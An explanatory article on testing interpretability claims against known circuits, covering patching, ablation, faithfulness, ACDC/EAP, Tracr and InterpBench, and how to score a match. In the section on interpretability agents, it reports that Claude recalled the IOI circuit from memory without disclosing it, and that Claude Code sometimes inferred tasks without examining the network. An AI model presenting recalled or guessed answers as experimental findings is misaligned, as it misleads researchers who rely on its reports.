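# Checking interpretability claims against known circuits: small validation sets and rank-based scores

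## What a circuit claim says and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of this work is localisation, in which a researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. These claims are hard to check because the network's algorithm came from training and nobody wrote it down. One check is to run the same search on networks where researchers already know which parts are responsible, and compare the answers. This comparison is easy to get wrong, mostly because there are few such networks but thousands of parts to search through.

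### The network as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream at any layer as the sum of the initial token vectors and everything that earlier heads and MLP layers have added.

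The input to a head is a sum, so a researcher can examine what each term contributes and treat the network as a graph in which each term is a connection. A node, or component, is a part of the network treated as one unit, here a head or an MLP layer. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component.

The standard test case is GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, plus 12 MLP layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in this network, of which 31,320 go into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP layers and 157 into the final output. This count treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs, which together determine where the head attends and what it copies. Counting the three as one input gives 11,611 edges, so the number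 of edges a method has to search is partly the researcher's choice.

A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". A logit is the raw score the network gives a possible next token, and the paper measured success by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

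Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others pass this on to the end of the sentence, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit includes 18% of all heads in the network, but Wang and colleagues give the share as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

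The basic tool for finding such heads is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation (its output on a given prompt) with its activation on another prompt and checks how the answer changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the network. The figures below for the first two runs come from *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that accompanies the widely used software library TransformerLens.

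1. In the clean run, GPT-2 Small receives "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.337. The researcher stores the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary". The right answer is now John, and the same difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.202.
3. In the patched run, the network receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one head with its stored output from the clean run. All later components recompute from there.
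4. The score of the head is the share of the gap that the patch closes: the patched value minus the corrupted value, divided by the clean value minus the corrupted value. If the patch moved the difference from −3.202 to −1.24 (an invented figure), the score would be 1.962 / 6.539, or 0.30. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.
5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other 143 heads.

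The notebook applies this to eight prompts, made from four sentence frames with two versions each. The ten heads with the largest effects fall into groups that Wang and colleagues had described. None of them are backup name movers, which take over only when someone disables the ordinary name movers.

The results of a patch depend on how the two prompts differ. The correct next word is a name in both prompts above, so a component that detects only that a name should come next behaves the same in both runs and scores zero, even if it is essential to the network's performance on the task.

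The direction of the patch also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain with a small example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a later head works only if two earlier heads both supply the right signal. The patching described above misses both earlier heads, because restoring one in a corrupted run has no effect while the other is still wrong. The reverse procedure, corrupting one head at a time in a clean run, finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head alone were enough, the reverse procedure would miss both.

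### Ablation and faithfulness

Patching a single head tests only that head, but a circuit claim also implies that the network could perform the task without the components outside the circuit. To test this, a researcher ablates those components, which means replacing their signals with something uninformative. There are three common replacements.

Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and point out that zero is arbitrary, because later components may depend on the signal's usual average level. Mean ablation therefore replaces the signal with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information that a name is repeated but keeps the information that a name is in that position. Resampling inserts the signal from another prompt, usually the corrupted twin, so each inserted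 value is one the network actually produces. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that switching the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of competing methods.

Hanna and colleagues use resampling on edges. They run the network on the clean prompt. At every component they add up the incoming signals, taking the current signal for an edge inside the circuit and the corrupted-run signal for an edge outside it. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run; with none it is the corrupted run. Faithfulness places the circuit on the scale between the two:

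f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the performance metric (for instance, the average logit difference), N is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the network. The value can exceed 1 because some components lower the metric and a circuit may leave them out. For IOI, GPT-2 Small has two such components, both attention heads that lower the correct name's logit.

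Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit keeps 87% of the network's performance, 3.10 out of 3.56. This ratio equals the faithfulness f only if m(∅) is zero. m(∅) is close to zero when the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", because John and Mary are then about equally likely. When the corrupted prompt replaces it with "Mary" instead, m(∅) is close to −3.56, and a circuit that still scored 3.10 would have a faithfulness of 6.66 / 7.12, or 0.94. Interpreting a faithfulness figure therefore requires knowing which ablation and corrupted prompts were used.

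### Automatic search: ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working back from the output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's signal with the corrupted one. It then compares the output probabilities with those of the intact network using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If this replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, and the order in which the algorithm visits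 the edges can affect the result.

ACDC needs a run of the network for every edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges at once. For each edge, EAP multiplies the change in the edge's signal from the clean run to the corrupted run by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with that signal. Scoring all 32,491 edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The estimate is accurate only if the metric changes linearly with the signal, and often it does not. On a small network that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's estimates and the true patching effects (R² = 0.27).

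EAP's estimate is worst where the metric is flat. Suppose a metric rises with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays constant, and the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge lowers the metric by 1, but EAP scores the edge at zero because the gradient at the clean value is zero. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients variant by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' token vectors (five in their experiments). If the signal changes linearly with the blend, its values at the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimated drop is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This is much closer to the true drop of 1, but it takes about five times as many gradient computations.

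### Two claims and two sample sizes

A claim that a circuit is correct needs different evidence from a claim that a method finds correct circuits. Wang and colleagues made the first kind of claim when they said that 26 heads perform IOI in GPT-2 Small. Conmy and colleagues made the second kind about ACDC, which they tested on circuits from earlier work.

A circuit claim concerns one network and one behaviour. Researchers can test it directly by intervening on that network, and they can generate more sentences if they need more data. High faithfulness does not settle the claim, because a circuit can score well while leaving out heads that the network uses. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit that left out two such groups, the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name. Its average logit difference was only 0.1 below the network's, while the full circuit's was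 0.46 below. Barez and colleagues consider it rare for a circuit to be small, necessary and sufficient at once.

A claim about a method is a prediction about behaviours that nobody has analysed yet. Testing it requires cases with ground truth, where we know which components or edges produce the behaviour. The most reliable ground truth comes from networks that researchers built or trained to contain a chosen circuit, as in the benchmark InterpBench. Many evaluations have instead treated a circuit that people found by hand as the right answer. Syed and colleagues did this, and concede that "human-found circuits are imperfect". The reasoning can also be circular if ACDC's recovery of the IOI heads is taken as support for both ACDC and the IOI circuit, since both rely on patching and could miss whatever patching misses.

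The two claims also have different sample sizes. For a claim about a circuit, the sample is the set of prompts. A single pair of prompts can mislead. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 Small has a built-in preference for "John" over "Mary" of about one logit, a third of the whole effect, which cancels only when the prompts also include the swapped version. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 IOI sentences. Averaging over that many gives a good estimate of an edge's effect in this network on sentences of this kind.

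For a claim about a method, the sample is the set of known circuits. Conmy and colleagues had five circuits with an end-to-end explanation, and Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three. Suppose a method recovers four circuits out of five, with 1,000 prompts for each. The 5,000 prompts make each of the five verdicts more reliable, but a method that works on only half of all circuits would recover at least four out of five 19% of the time (6 chances in 32), however many prompts are used. This calculation also treats the five circuits as independent draws, so it overstates the evidence when several come from the same network.

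The same distinction determines how to divide the data. Every method has settings, such as τ in ACDC, k in EAP, the ablation, the metric, and the corrupted prompts, and these can change the results a great deal. Conmy and colleagues saw ACDC go from poor to perfect recovery on two small artificial networks when they patched with zeros instead of corrupted activations. Researchers who choose settings by looking at results should therefore choose them on a calibration set and report results on a separate evaluation set. New prompts are enough to evaluate a claim about a circuit, but a claim about a method has to be tested on new circuits. Suppose a researcher tunes τ until ACDC matches the IOI circuit on 500 sentences, then reports the match on 500 new IOI sentences. The second result shows that the search is stable from one batch of sentences to the next, but it doesn't test whether ACDC finds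 circuits, because the evaluation set contains no new ones.

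## Choosing a network whose circuit is known

Researchers have three main ways to get a network whose circuit they know. They can take a trained network in which someone has worked out a circuit by hand, compile a program into a network's weights, or train a network to force it to use a given circuit. Hand-found circuits come from realistic networks but may be wrong or incomplete. Compiled circuits are known with certainty, but their networks look very little like trained ones. Training a circuit into a network is meant to provide some of the realism of the first method and some of the certainty of the second.

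### Circuits found by hand

The IOI circuit's reported score of 87% depends heavily on the measurement method, but some evaluations still treat the circuit as certain. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which introduces a new search method, calls the circuit "ground-truth" and scores methods by how much of it they recover when they select 50 to 200 nodes.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' circuit in several other ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating the heads outside a circuit leaves every connection between circuit heads intact, including connections that are not part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that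 the isolated circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the whole network does. Scores fell when they used resampled activations instead of averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for heads. Scores also fell when they ablated at every token position, and rose when they averaged over more prompts.

A circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the network's. Suppose the network's difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3 (invented figures). The ratio of the averages is 2.5 / 3, or 83%, but the average of the two ratios, 200% and 60%, is 130%. Averaging the ratios also gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands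 of percent, which can happen when the network's difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with the Docstring circuit, which completes parameter names in the documentation of Python functions. Heimersheim and Janiak had found this circuit by hand in a four-layer network without MLP layers. They tested it by resampling the heads outside it and counting how often the right name still ranked first. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resampling. Its scores dropped a lot when they kept only the token positions named in the circuit, which suggests that relevant computation also happens at other positions.

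A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays helps explain why the two ablations differ. Mean-ablating the whole network removes the evidence for the right answer, so the network is right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing at random among the three possible sports. Resampling the whole network also adds evidence for a wrong answer, because the inserted signals come from an athlete who plays a different sport, so the network is right 0% of the time.

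Hand-found circuits can also omit important components. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, resampled the components of GPT-2 Small one at a time on 10,000 IOI sentences and counted wrong answers. Resampling the first MLP layer produced a wrong answer 99.9% of the time, yet this layer is not in the reference circuit, because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. A method that ranked it first would get no credit. Among the other components, the median error rate was 1.4% inside the circuit and 0.8% outside, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. These rates include any mistakes the network makes without intervention, so a low rate is weak evidence about the component resampled. Still, the results show that resampling components one at a time does not distinguish the IOI circuit well from the rest of the network.

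### Circuits compiled from programs

One way to remove the uncertainty is to write the algorithm first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. Their main example computes, at each position of a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

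1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the first step, which handles each position separately, into an MLP layer, and the other two steps into an attention head. It also gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Of the stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the tokens and their positions, and two hold the marks and the fractions. The compiled network alternates two attention layers with two MLP layers, and the first and last of the four do nothing. Every weight follows from the program, so we know exactly what the network computes.

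Miller and colleagues used this same program to show that it can still be unclear which edges belong to the circuit. The attention head needs the marks from the MLP layer, but it also needs to know which positions come earlier, and it gets this directly from the input. The head uses nothing else from the edge that connects it to the input. Resampling that edge changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt. Setting it to zero removes the positions and breaks the output. The edge is therefore in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

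When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two artificial networks made with Tracr, it did poorly until they patched with zeros. This was because the reference circuits included edges that only zero ablation requires, while ACDC and the two other methods in the comparison searched by resampling. Miller and colleagues removed those edges from the reference circuits and adapted the other two methods to score edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

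Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher chooses an ablation. That choice should depend on the question being asked, because the ablation determines what counts as part of the task. For IOI, zero ablation is suited to studying how GPT-2 Small comes to produce a name at all, while mean ablation is suited to studying how it picks the right name when a name should come next. The reference circuit and the method under test should therefore use the same ablation. This is easy to arrange with a compiled network, because a researcher can work out the right edges for each ablation from the program.

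Compiled networks are unrealistic. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the networks' weights and activations are zero and that the networks have no superposition, which means storing many features in fewer dimensions by letting them overlap. Researchers believe superposition is common in trained networks. RASP also cannot express a component that only makes some next tokens more or less likely, as many heads in language models do. A method could succeed by exploiting the tidy layout, so Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have, so a failure is not conclusive either.

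Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A program that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction). The compressed network encoded each number's target position differently, even though the training penalised differences from the original at every layer, so the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly.

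### Training a circuit into a network

Gupta and colleagues built the benchmark InterpBench with a training method that checks the mechanism as well as the output. They begin with a program whose circuit they know and a new transformer, and assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer. The basic method, interchange intervention training (IIT), comes from Geiger and colleagues (2022). One training step goes as follows:

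1. Draw two inputs, a base b and a source s, and pick one step V of the program.
2. Run the program on b, but replace the result of V with the result it has on s.
3. Run the transformer on b, but replace the output of the component assigned to V with its output on s.
4. Penalise the difference between the two final outputs.

With P for the program, N for the transformer and Π(V) for the component assigned to V, the penalty is

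L_IIT = Loss( P(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) )

The replacement in the transformer is the resampling described earlier, used here as a training signal. However, IIT never intervenes on components without an assigned step, so training doesn't prevent them from contributing to the answer.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. To fill in their example with invented functions, suppose node A computes 3x + 2, node B computes x, node C computes −x, and the network outputs their sum. For x = 1 the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Replacing A's signal with its value for x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, the same result as in the program, so the IIT loss is zero. But B and C still affect the output. Replacing only B's signal with its value for x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. A good localisation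 method would report B and C, and an evaluation based on the circuit labels would count both as errors.

The strict version, SIIT, adds a second loss for this case. It picks a component U with no assigned step, replaces its output with the one from s, and penalises any departure from the correct answer y for the base input:

L_strict = Loss( y(b), N(b; U ← s) )

In the example, this loss penalises the gap between 8 and 5. A further term penalises wrong answers in ordinary runs without any replacement.

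Gupta and colleagues accept a network only after testing it on two measures, using inputs held out from training. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the program give the same output after the same replacement is made in both. Strict interchange intervention accuracy is the share in which the network's output stays the same when they replace the signal of an unassigned component. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both measures reached 100%. Some later networks fall slightly short. For example, one that counts how often each token occurs reaches 99.62% on the strict measure.

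Replacing one unassigned component at a time can miss components that back each other up. For the later networks, Gupta and colleagues therefore replaced a random selection of the unassigned components at once, half of them on average. They did not do this for the 16 main networks.

### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 of which implement RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an earlier collection called TracrBench. The remaining network implements a simplified IOI circuit with three kinds of head. The programs are small. One flags spam keywords, for example, and another removes repeated tokens. Each network does only one task. Tracr usually uses one or two heads per layer, but Gupta and colleagues used up to four so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. Their labels apply to whole heads and don't distinguish between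 a head's query, key and value. They used the 16 main networks to compare five localisation methods.

To test how realistic SIIT and Tracr networks are, Gupta and colleagues compared them with "natural" networks, trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the natural network's weight distribution, where 0 means identical, was 0.16 for SIIT and 6.87 for Tracr. They also ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, ablated everything it rejected, and recorded the accuracy that remained. Averaged over five tasks, these accuracies had a correlation with those of the natural networks of 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr.

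SIIT networks resemble ordinarily trained networks more than compiled ones do, but the ordinarily trained networks in this comparison are equally small and do the same single task, so it doesn't show that SIIT networks resemble language models. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in SIIT networks are very small, possibly because they trained the networks to 100% on both measures. This could put gradient-based methods such as EAP at a disadvantage.

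The labels also depend on the ablation. For four of the 16 main networks, the table gives the share of outputs that changed when Gupta and colleagues intervened on one component at a time. Where this share differs between components, the table gives the lowest and highest values.

| Task | In circuit, resampled | Outside, resampled | In circuit, set to zero | Outside, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
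| Fraction of "x" tokens | 100% | 0–9% | 72–97% | 0–43% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | 71–99% | 0% | 82–98% | 0–100% |
| Flag spam keywords | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Is each token's length odd or even? | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The labels are almost exactly right under resampling. Under zero ablation, removing components outside the circuit can have large effects, and in the spam network removing the circuit itself has no effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Part of the explanation is that the strict loss penalizes a component only if replacing its signal from one input with its signal from another changes the answer. A component that always adds the same amount is not penalized, but setting it to zero removes that amount. As with the position edge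 in the compiled network, a method that searches by zero ablation needs a different reference circuit here.

A correct circuit can score badly on a faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the known circuit at once, the 14 networks with categorical answers had accuracies between 63% and 100%. The two with numerical answers had accuracies of 0% and 53%, counting an answer as right if it was within 0.05. Widening the tolerance to 0.25 raised the 0% to 84%. Replacing many signals at once can put a network into states it never reaches on real inputs, so a low score does not prove the circuit is wrong.

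### Networks trained to have readable circuits

Another recent approach is to train networks whose circuits are small enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. These nodes are much smaller than attention heads, often single neurons or channels of a head. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with similar overall performance.

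One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer detects where a quotation mark occurs and whether it is single or double, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end. Gao and colleagues also found a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. They predicted from this that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full network did make those mistakes. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than a high faithfulness score on the inputs used to find it.

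But Gao and colleagues found these circuits after training, by pruning with mean ablation, rather than planting them. The circuits therefore have the same status as hand-found ones, although the networks are much easier to inspect. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results and presented evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the network's real computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This makes the networks promising test cases, but a researcher who can explain individual weights still has to find out which ones a given task uses.

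*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines cross-layer transcoders on a toy network that computes logical functions and whose circuit is known. Cross-layer transcoders are networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers with more readable parts, which researchers then use to trace circuits. In the toy network, the transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of separate one-step circuits. Knowing the true circuit makes this error detectable, whereas a test of behaviour alone would have missed it because the output matched the original network's.

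### When the tested system already knows the answer

Unlike ACDC, a language model may have been trained on text about the IOI circuit. This has become a problem because researchers now use language-model agents for interpretability, including to explain what each component does after it has been located. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that researchers had already explained. These ranged from 8 heads that complete acronyms in GPT-2 Small to 64 heads in LLaMA-7B that track which object is in which box.

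The agent received 20 prompts and the list of components in the circuit. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and wrote a description, using 14.2 tool calls on average. A further step grouped components with the same role. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper. The agent's results were competitive with the experts' explanations but rarely matched them completely. Overall, they were no better than those of a one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run its own experiments.

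Some disagreements came from the reference explanations. One earlier paper described a head in the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked this description on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This kind of scoring counts an agent as wrong for rejecting the published label, even though the agent may be right.

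Agreement was just as hard to interpret. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed individual heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, and still made mistakes, so a reader of its reports would have had no sign that it might be recalling the circuit. For the box-tracking task, Claude did not claim to know the published result but could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

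To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its IOI results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled part exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so memory alone cannot account for the agent's performance. Before the fall, the agent may have been using its memory, or it may still have been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

Their proposed remedy does without published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. Haklay and colleagues swap the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it copies (OV). They measure how far the output probabilities move using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and define the distance between two heads as

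d = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The silhouette score rates a grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. Across five of the tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, higher scores went with closer agreement with the experts (a rank correlation of 0.74), but for IOI in Pythia-160M there was almost no relation (0.03). The score also ignores the descriptions, so an agent that grouped the heads perfectly would get the same score even if it gave every group the wrong role. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept.

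Planted circuits offer a more direct solution, because the right answer comes from a program that few people have written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 InterpBench networks and traces each of their 163 circuit components to the line of the program it implements. The paper leaves out IOI because agents may have memorised it. Its agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. The agent must give each component one of five role tags and a written description, and also describe what the whole network does.

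| Model behind the agent | Correct role tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Two language models judged the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores each time. The descriptions are more informative than the tags, because an agent could often guess the tags. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 43 components tagged "aggregator" or "router". It has 120 MLP components and 120 components with one of the other three tags. If these matching counts refer to the same components, an agent could get 104 of the 163 tags right (64%) without running an experiment, by answering "aggregator" for every attention component and "mapper" for every MLP component.

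The agent can also guess the overall task, since it sees five examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. An evaluation should therefore record which experiments the agent ran, as well as exclude memorised circuits. InterpBench's labels are also public, so later language models may have seen them in training, and researchers will need to keep planting new circuits.

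Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a 10-component circuit for adding three numbers. They used their own interventions to establish each component's reference role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro had narrowly the best descriptions on the planted circuits but got only 1 right here, often because it mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason to also check results from planted circuits on a naturally trained network, even if the reference there is less certain.

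## Deciding what counts as a match

Even when the circuit is known, researchers must decide what a method has to return to count as having found it. They choose whether to compare nodes or edges, whether to count an attention head once or separately at each token position, and how large a circuit to allow. They also decide whether to accept different parts that do the same job. The same output can get different scores depending on these choices.

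### Units and circuit size

Matching nodes is lenient, because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. They act on the name movers' queries, which determine what a head looks for, rather than their keys, which determine what each position offers. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) checked this on 100 prompts by ranking the inputs to the name movers. The S-inhibition heads ranked first for the queries but tenth for the keys. A node match ignores this difference, as does an edge match that treats query, key and value as one input.

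Token positions raise a similar problem. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the heads that detect a duplicate act at the second occurrence of the repeated name, while the S-inhibition heads and name movers act at the end of the sentence. Matching whole heads gives full credit to a method that finds the right head at the wrong position. Matching by position is stricter, but it raises the number of candidates from 144 heads to 2,304 head-position pairs for a 16-token sentence. Automated methods usually make one decision per edge for all positions, so researchers can compare those methods' results only on whole heads and edges.

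The allowed size matters because recall, the share of the reference circuit that a method returns, never falls when the method returns more. Returning the whole network gives a recall of 100%, so the recall scores for IOI in *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) are hard to interpret without precision, the share of the returned nodes that belong to the reference. Fixing the size makes methods easier to compare, but it keeps recall below 100% if the limit is smaller than the reference. It also suits some methods badly. ACDC's threshold determines how many edges remain, so an evaluator has to rank its edges before cutting the list to a fixed length.

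### How many heads are in the IOI circuit?

Recent papers such as *Every Component Is a Lookup* and *Beyond Patching* (2026) keep Wang and colleagues' count of 26 heads. Seth and colleagues use only 15 in their toolkit, CircuitKIT. They omit one of the seven original groups, the two heads that push against the correct name, so at least nine heads from the other groups must be missing too. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) judges recovery in a case study by only the four S-inhibition heads.

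Some of this variation is reasonable. A description of the network's normal operation, for example, could leave out the backup name movers. But the choice of heads has a large effect on recall. The best-matching method in Seth and colleagues' comparison had 10 of their 15 heads among its top 15 components, a recall of 67%. Another of its components was an MLP layer, and any of the remaining four could be among the 11 heads missing from the shorter list, so its recall against all 26 heads would be between 38% and 54%. Even 15 correct heads would give a recall of only 58%.

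The four-head reference is more extreme, because a method that returned only the S-inhibition heads would have 100% recall against it but 15% against the original circuit. The case study found that combining EAP with pruning kept all four heads, while EAP alone lost some. This supports a claim about those heads, but the paper makes the broader claim that the combined method captures the complete circuit.

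*Beyond Patching* also says that its method recovers the canonical IOI circuit. The method found seven task-specific heads, six of which are among the circuit's 26, giving a precision of 86% but a recall of 23%. The paper notes that the seventh head is in the same layer as an S-inhibition head, but this is weak evidence that it belongs to the circuit. Each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Small contains at least one circuit head, so a rule that accepted any head in the same layer as a circuit head would accept all 60 heads in those layers.

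### Converting nodes into edges

If the reference consists of nodes and the method returns edges, researchers have to convert one into the other. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran into a problem with this conversion when they used the planted circuits in InterpBench. The benchmark's own evaluator works on nodes and replaces only the outputs of components outside the circuit. Each network also comes with a list of edges, so the obvious conversion is to copy that list into an edge evaluator.

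Suppose a circuit consists of components A and B, and the program passes A's result only to B. The listed edges run from the input to A, from A to B, and from B to the output. The node evaluator leaves A's output intact everywhere, including where it feeds directly into the network's final output. An edge evaluator that keeps only the listed edges replaces this direct contribution. If the trained network relies on that contribution, the known circuit will appear to fail.

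Geng and colleagues therefore kept every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit. This increased the number of edges from the 30 listed to 587 in their largest example, and from 9–20 to 72–177 in the nine others. They then ran the node and edge versions on two sets of 100 prompts, using resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. Both versions gave the same answer at every scored position, and their logits differed by less than 10⁻¹². They excluded InterpBench's simplified IOI network because they could not resolve its conversion.

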